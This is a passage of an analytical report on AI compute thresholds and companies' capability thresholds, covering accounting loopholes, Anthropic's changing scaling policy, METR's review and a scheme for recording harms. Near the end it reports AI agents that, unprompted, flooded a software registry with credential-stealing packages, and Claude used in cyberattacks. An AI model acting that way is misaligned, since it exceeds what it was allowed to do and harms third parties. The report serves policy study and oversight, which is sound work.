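A small group of very large sequence models crossed the 10^23 threshold, partly because growth in the field had slowed. Villalobos and Atanasov found rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and a marked slowdown afterwards. But size is a poor guide to what a biological model is for. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models, which generate sequences, use about ten times as much compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structure. A specialised model could therefore be the best at its task and still fall below the threshold.

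Of 1,196 biological models that Epoch AI collected from the period after September 2024, 253 were fine-tuned from an existing model, most often from ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta that stayed below 10^23. The lower threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer that mixed DNA sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text would have faced the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

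### Capable models below the thresholds

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known capable model below 10^25. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental version, took about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Adding that to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 gives about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 3 × 10^24 to pretrain. OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably below 10^25 too.

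In September 2025 Epoch AI observed that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 line.

OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more compute for each new GPT generation, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing this pattern would have required 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch concluded that GPT-5 instead very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on later training stages for a smaller model. If the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 FLOP. If the higher estimate is right, GPT-5 could have been above or below that line. If Epoch is right, a compute threshold set between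 the two models would have caught GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model of 2025.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on compute at the leading companies came from outside those companies. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic added that many had used considerably less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

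This is stronger evidence than a benchmark estimate, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones make up "most". McCandlish also didn't say how the compute was counted, so it is unclear whether the total includes the compute a larger Claude model used to generate synthetic data, or the original training of an older model that Anthropic then trained further.

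Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the compute used in training runs, replied to backslashN with a guess at the list. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26, and possibly Opus 5.0 too. The statement is compatible with the larger Mythos and Fable models being above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He assumes 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. Others had guessed as much as 10^27 for Mythos, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips.

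Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, so even a careful outsider with a detailed model of chip costs could overestimate training compute by a factor of three or more. He now thinks the models are smaller and that Anthropic used a different number format. His revision makes Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for the original Opus 4 seem less reliable, although McCandlish's statement doesn't cover that model, which came out in 2025.

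The disclosure means that some of the most capable models on the market in 2026 were probably not "frontier models" under California's SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above 10^26, but duties tied to a particular frontier model would not apply to an Opus model below that threshold. All of these models could still be well above the EU's threshold.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
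|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, or about 2 × 10^26 from its cost | Yes | Uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Probably | Uncertain |
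| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 | Probably | Uncertain |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | At most 10^26 | Probably | No |

### How the accounting moves a model

Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. The method of counting the rest therefore made little difference then, but it can determine whether a newer model crosses a threshold.

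Distillation changes the total most. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and has a teacher model with 200 billion parameters process the same tokens so that the student can imitate its output. Training the student takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter for each token, which adds 6 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25. If the developer also trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens, that took another 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of 3.2 × 10^25.

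Each of these totals is a defensible measure of the compute that went into the student. The EU's guidelines leave out the teacher's own training but count private synthetic data, so they would probably give the middle figure. Most rules would count only the student's training run. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, whose training compute is estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies distill models mainly to make them faster and cheaper to run, so the practice would be common even without legal thresholds.

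Synthetic data usually makes a smaller difference. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch regards as an extreme case. But adding a quarter to a model's compute would raise it from 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25. The compute used for synthetic data is harder to define when a developer uses models to grade, filter and rewrite text, or to build whole practice tasks, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

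Reinforcement learning once used too little compute to affect these counts. Epoch estimated in 2025 that its compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. A model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and a tenth as much reinforcement learning has used 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in all. If the developer multiplies the reinforcement learning by ten and changes nothing else, the total rises to 1.4 × 10^26 and the model crosses the American threshold, but a database that records only pretraining would still list it at 7 × 10^25.

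Pistillo and Villalobos examined such techniques as legal loopholes that make a model more capable without adding to the compute a rule counts. They found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning at all, and proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They found that fine-tuning at about that level improved a language model's performance by roughly 2 percent. That result comes from an older kind of fine-tuning and looks far too low for reasoning models. R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

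Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that having a model learn from an existing one could reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and suggested that regulators take this into account. A model trained this way with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25. They also considered model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training instead of starting again. This saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. If only the new computation counted, a model that would need 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch could therefore be counted at between 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25.

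Pistillo and Villalobos's largest adjustment is for inference, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount on each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26, but every threshold would still count it as a 10^24 FLOP model. They caution that these factors come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them and are still too rough to write into law.

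Nesov, replying to backslashN, raises a further problem with number formats. Chips work faster when they use fewer digits. Older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one, and the newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. The thresholds count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The same Rubin chips running for the same time could perform 5 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format or 2.2 × 10^26 in the 8-bit one. A developer that switched to the 8-bit format to save money could therefore cross the threshold without buying more chips.

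### Forecasts compared with the record

In spring 2025 two groups forecast how many models would exceed fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, then divided it among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models of one size together received about ten times as much compute as models a tenth as large, which implies roughly the same number of models in each tenfold band. In the forecast, the top band gains about 15 new models a year, so that many would exceed a threshold at the bottom of the band. Once the largest run had grown tenfold, two bands would lie above the same threshold, and about 30 new models a year would exceed it. The forecast number of models above a fixed threshold therefore grows faster every year.

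Epoch AI projected the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It counted only "notable" models that involved a new training run, so V3 and R1 count as one model. Epoch's low and high figures are scenarios, while Kumar and Manning's are the ends of a 90 percent confidence interval.

| Forecast | Threshold | By | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2026 | – | 10 | – |
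| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

Known crossings of 10^26 fall well short of these numbers. At the start of 2026 there were two firm cases and two doubtful ones, against a forecast of 10. A few large Claude models have probably crossed since then, but the number of named candidates is still below even Epoch's low scenario for the start of 2027.

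Secrecy explains some of the shortfall. Google and OpenAI may have trained several models above 10^26 without outsiders being able to prove it. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. But McCandlish's statement suggests part of the shortfall is real, since a company with enough money and chips for such runs mostly stayed below the threshold.

Both forecasts assumed that training runs would keep growing at roughly their old pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed frontier training compute as having grown fivefold a year since 2020. If it had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the largest run would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest publicly known run. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

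Developers would have to train about 40 more models above 10^26 FLOP in two years to reach even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for that threshold. Their range for 10^25 looks easier to reach. Epoch's count of models above 10^25 FLOP rose by 13 in the first half of 2025, and at the same pace it would reach about 124 by the end of 2028.

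## Checking the thresholds that AI companies set themselves

Legislators resorted to counting computation because nobody can test a model before it exists. AI companies can test their own models as they build them, and since 2023 the leading ones have written policies that name a dangerous ability and promise certain safeguards once a model has it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of the promises are voluntary, but a company that makes one is claiming more than legislators do in their laws. It is in effect predicting that it will notice when a model reaches the threshold and that the safeguards will be ready by then.

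### What the companies first promised

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, such as Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much more useful than a search engine. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It also reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. A model that met neither condition still qualified if it could meet one after further work costing less than 1 percent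 of what its training cost.

Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what its security measures could handle. It would not release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe, and it would define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. A footnote added that Anthropic's models posing a catastrophic risk would not be acceptable even if other companies' models did too.

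Anthropic also had to retest whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of improvements to a finished model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so the rule covered models that had improved through better methods alone. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer, so that if a model passed, a successor with four times the effective compute would still be below the threshold when it was tested.

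OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards on, and would stop developing any model that stayed at critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI planned to retest at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise.

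### The thresholds as they now stand

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework kept only two levels, High and Critical, and three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Google DeepMind still uses its Critical Capability Levels and added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

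Anthropic has rewritten its policy far more, and it logs each change, usually with a reason, so its thresholds can be followed step by step. The version in force in December 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.
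- A model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of that kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets, and the systems are capable enough that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems can fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically accelerate it. For now Anthropic assesses this only for AI research.

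A company can meet the last of these in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

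This list has no threshold for cyberattacks. In 2023 Anthropic named cyber threats as a kind of misuse its policy should address, and it expected to work with experts on tests for them before models posed a substantial risk.

### The first crossings in biology

Anthropic predicted in 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements might start to apply "in the next year or two". The forecast was good, as the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later, on 22 May 2025.

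The most informative test was a trial in which people without expertise tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card (the report on abilities and risks that a company publishes with a new model), participants scored 25 percent on average with only the internet and 63 percent when they also had Opus 4. A group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and Anthropic left that model at ASL-2. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had passed it.

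The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also restricted exemptions to trusted users, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards), and tightened its defences against theft of the model's weights.

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI too said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its conversations, and prepared to ban offending accounts. In August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached an alert threshold that Google sets below the critical level to give itself time to respond.

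### Showing that a model crossed, and failing to rule it out

In each of these cases, the company acted because it could not show that its model wasn't dangerous. This matters for scoring, because ruling out danger requires different evidence from establishing it.

A model that fails exam questions on handling viruses lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, so the company can easily rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If the model passes, it has that knowledge, but a novice using it might still fail in the laboratory for lack of practical skill, materials or patience, so a pass doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold. Once models score near the top of all such tests, which researchers call saturation, the company can no longer use these quick tests to rule out a crossing.

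Anthropic (2026) described this "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive trial that compared people working in a real laboratory with and without a model's help, and found those results ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

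Applying safeguards to a model that might be dangerous was reasonable when they were affordable, and Anthropic reports that its ASL-3 safeguards were. But a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous can hardly persuade competitors and governments that other companies' models are. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade them, and it concedes that this mostly did not happen.

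The date of a precautionary activation records when the company lost confidence that its model lacked the ability in question. The ability itself may have arrived earlier, later or not at all. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. A model that looked safe in such a test had therefore not shown everything it could do. Anthropic had also not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict a buffer with confidence. It judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal, and with the models of 2024 it was probably right.

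### Cyberattack

Google gave its first warning in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but, in Google's judgement, not the critical level. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had trained to find software vulnerabilities, became the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. It reserved some riskier uses for verified security professionals.

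That release led to a dispute about which safeguards the threshold required, although neither side contested that the model had crossed it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving and that OpenAI had not put them in place. It said OpenAI had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI denied this, saying those safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

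| Domain | Model | Date | What the company concluded | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out a crossing | ASL-3 classifiers and security |
| Biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, as a precaution | Refusals, monitors, account bans |
| Biology and chemistry | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Further testing and safeguards |
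| Cyberattack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not | Response plan and more frequent testing |
| Cyberattack | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, as a precaution | Some uses limited to verified users |

### AI research, where the tests ran out first

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement,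 Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work.

As its tests neared their ceiling, Anthropic relied more on asking its staff how much the models helped them. LessWrong user wunan pointed to a system card in which every AI research test was near saturation and heavy users reported a median twofold productivity gain. A later survey put the gain from Claude Mythos at fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says one straightforward reading of that figure is that the models were as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, and judges this very unlikely.

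METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's use of such a survey in its Risk Report of February 2026. METR was unlikely to be hostile to Anthropic, since it had advised the company on the original policy under its former name, ARC Evals. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. The survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

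The difficulty extends beyond one company. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models for METR in November 2026 and found that the relevant abilities were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

### Which promises held

The biology threshold worked fairly well. Opus 4 was released with its safeguards in place, and Anthropic has continued to improve them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September.

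Many other promises changed, sometimes at awkward times. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy and demoted its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. It said that such abilities, at the level first considered, would not need ASL-3 safeguards. The same revision doubled the interval for retesting improved models from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to run tests often when they should have been improving them. The revision kept the fourfold rule for effective compute. Version 3.4 instead calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

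In March 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it switched on ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Both points are plausible, but they were equally plausible a year earlier, and changing the standard so soon before having to meet it invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old one.

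The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise. Version 3.0 separated the safeguards that Anthropic would adopt on its own from those that it recommended for the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

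GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts much of this. It considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not honour, but leaves open whether the change would do good overall. That would depend on how Anthropic applied it and how competitors reacted.

Being honest about a broken constraint has some value, but the change badly weakened the original idea, because the 2023 promise was meant to bind precisely when it became hard to keep. The footnote about other companies' models is in effect gone too. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Two firm commitments to delay remain, and both depend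 on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Anthropic then revised the AI research threshold twice more as its models approached it. In April 2026 it specified that "double the rate of progress" referred to the models' abilities, not to the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI doubles the rate of progress only by restoring it to its usual pace, when it would otherwise have slowed to half. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress held steady by opposing forces might simply continue at the same pace. This reasoning is defensible, but the change made the threshold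 harder to meet only four months before Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

OpenAI also softened its framework. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and chose to handle it through its usage policies instead. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say so publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had quietly narrowed an earlier promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewrite rest on the same argument about competition, so one developer's weak safeguards could now lead both companies to loosen theirs.

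### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August 2026, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside check so far on any of these thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

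Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence is a capability index that Anthropic adapted from one of Epoch AI's. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

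That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

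The result depends heavily on which models are counted. In an earlier fit to eight of its leading models, Anthropic found that the index rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was back within a point of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that nothing else had changed. Including the internal models makes that conclusion much harder to defend. It also raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had given in a recent system card, to 1.9.

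METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned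 check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR was not fully independent. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It still stated prominently how much was missing, which counts in its favour given that incentive.

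A companion piece dealt with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which Anthropic had told the public three months earlier, in August, that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

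### Whether Anthropic had crossed

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared her METR colleagues' findings with the wording of the policy and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion they had not drawn. She did not take part in their assessment or see the unredacted text.

Cotra also worked out what a doubling would imply for the researchers, which Anthropic's own example helps to show. Training compute grows threefold in a year whatever the researchers do, so to reach 81-fold growth in effective compute, they would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient in that year. The normal gain is 3 times, so a gain of 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress speeding up by two to three times. Her simple model gives equal weight to researchers' labour and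 the computation they need for experiments, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling it would take four times the labour, and tripling it nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which leads her to a rough figure of ten times the labour.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with the calculated figure of ten. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and ten is more than twice the speed-up that Redwood Research had found very unlikely for Mythos. Either the internal models had improved a great deal since, or one of the steps in the calculation is wrong.

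A more basic problem with her verdict is the baseline. The policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. METR's baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for the company. If progress had been 20 percent faster in an earlier period, an acceleration of 1.9 would be only about 1.6 under the policy's definition. The public evidence is consistent with the claim that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but doesn't establish it.

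Anthropic had warned in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

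Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required the company to stop training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. For the AI research threshold, the current policy sets out plans for ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, regular checks on how Claude behaves, and published Risk Reports with outside review. The firmest commitment is to full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but has not named a model that crossed it, so it is unclear from the wording alone whether this commitment has taken effect.

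## Recording what harm followed, and whether a threshold reached it

A list of crossings shows which models met a threshold's condition, but not whether harm followed. We also need a list of harms and a consistent way to match them to crossings.

### How to keep the record

The scorer has to decide what counts as a materialised risk before looking at any incidents, because it is easy to stretch a later definition to fit whatever happened. The safest source for the definition is the threshold texts, because they predate the events. Executive Order 14110 listed help with weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control in 2023, and California's SB 53 listed much the same risks in September 2025. A workable rule is to count a risk as materialised if a model did one of the things the text listed, or helped someone do it, and this affected somebody who had not agreed to take part.

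The rule leaves out scale on purpose, because the scorer grades that separately:

- **Minor:** a model used an outside system without permission, and the owner lost little beyond the time spent cleaning up.
- **Moderate:** the model took private data or passwords, or disrupted a service.
- **Serious:** somebody was hurt, or the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars.
- **Catastrophic:** more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries, or the damage exceeded $1 billion. This is SB 53's own line.

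The boundaries in the middle are arbitrary, but they do less mischief if the scorer fixes them first.

Each entry should name the exact model, since a product often runs on several. It should also give separate dates for the harm, its detection and its disclosure, which can be months apart. The scorer then records whether each threshold covered the model and whether its incident trigger covered the event. Either answer can be "unknown", which is common.

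Scorers should record actual harm, near misses and capability shown only in tests separately. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during controlled tests. This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, but nobody outside the tests was harmed. Counting it as harm would make a threshold that had prompted good testing look like a failure.

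### Cyberattacks directed by people

Criminals and spies were using frontier models before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did most of the work in the campaign, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Both cases caused at least moderate harm. Claude Code can run on several Claude models, so we can't tell from the product name alone whether the model used was above a compute threshold.

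SB 53 would have been hard to apply to such attacks even if it had been in force. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as AGORA reproduces it, covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model through an attack provides that oversight, so on a plain reading the attack could do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. The spying campaign is a closer case because the people behind it intervened at only a few points.

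### Models that entered outside systems on their own

In the best-known incidents of 2026, nobody had told the models to attack the systems they entered. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes two that happened before the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In one of them, in May, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

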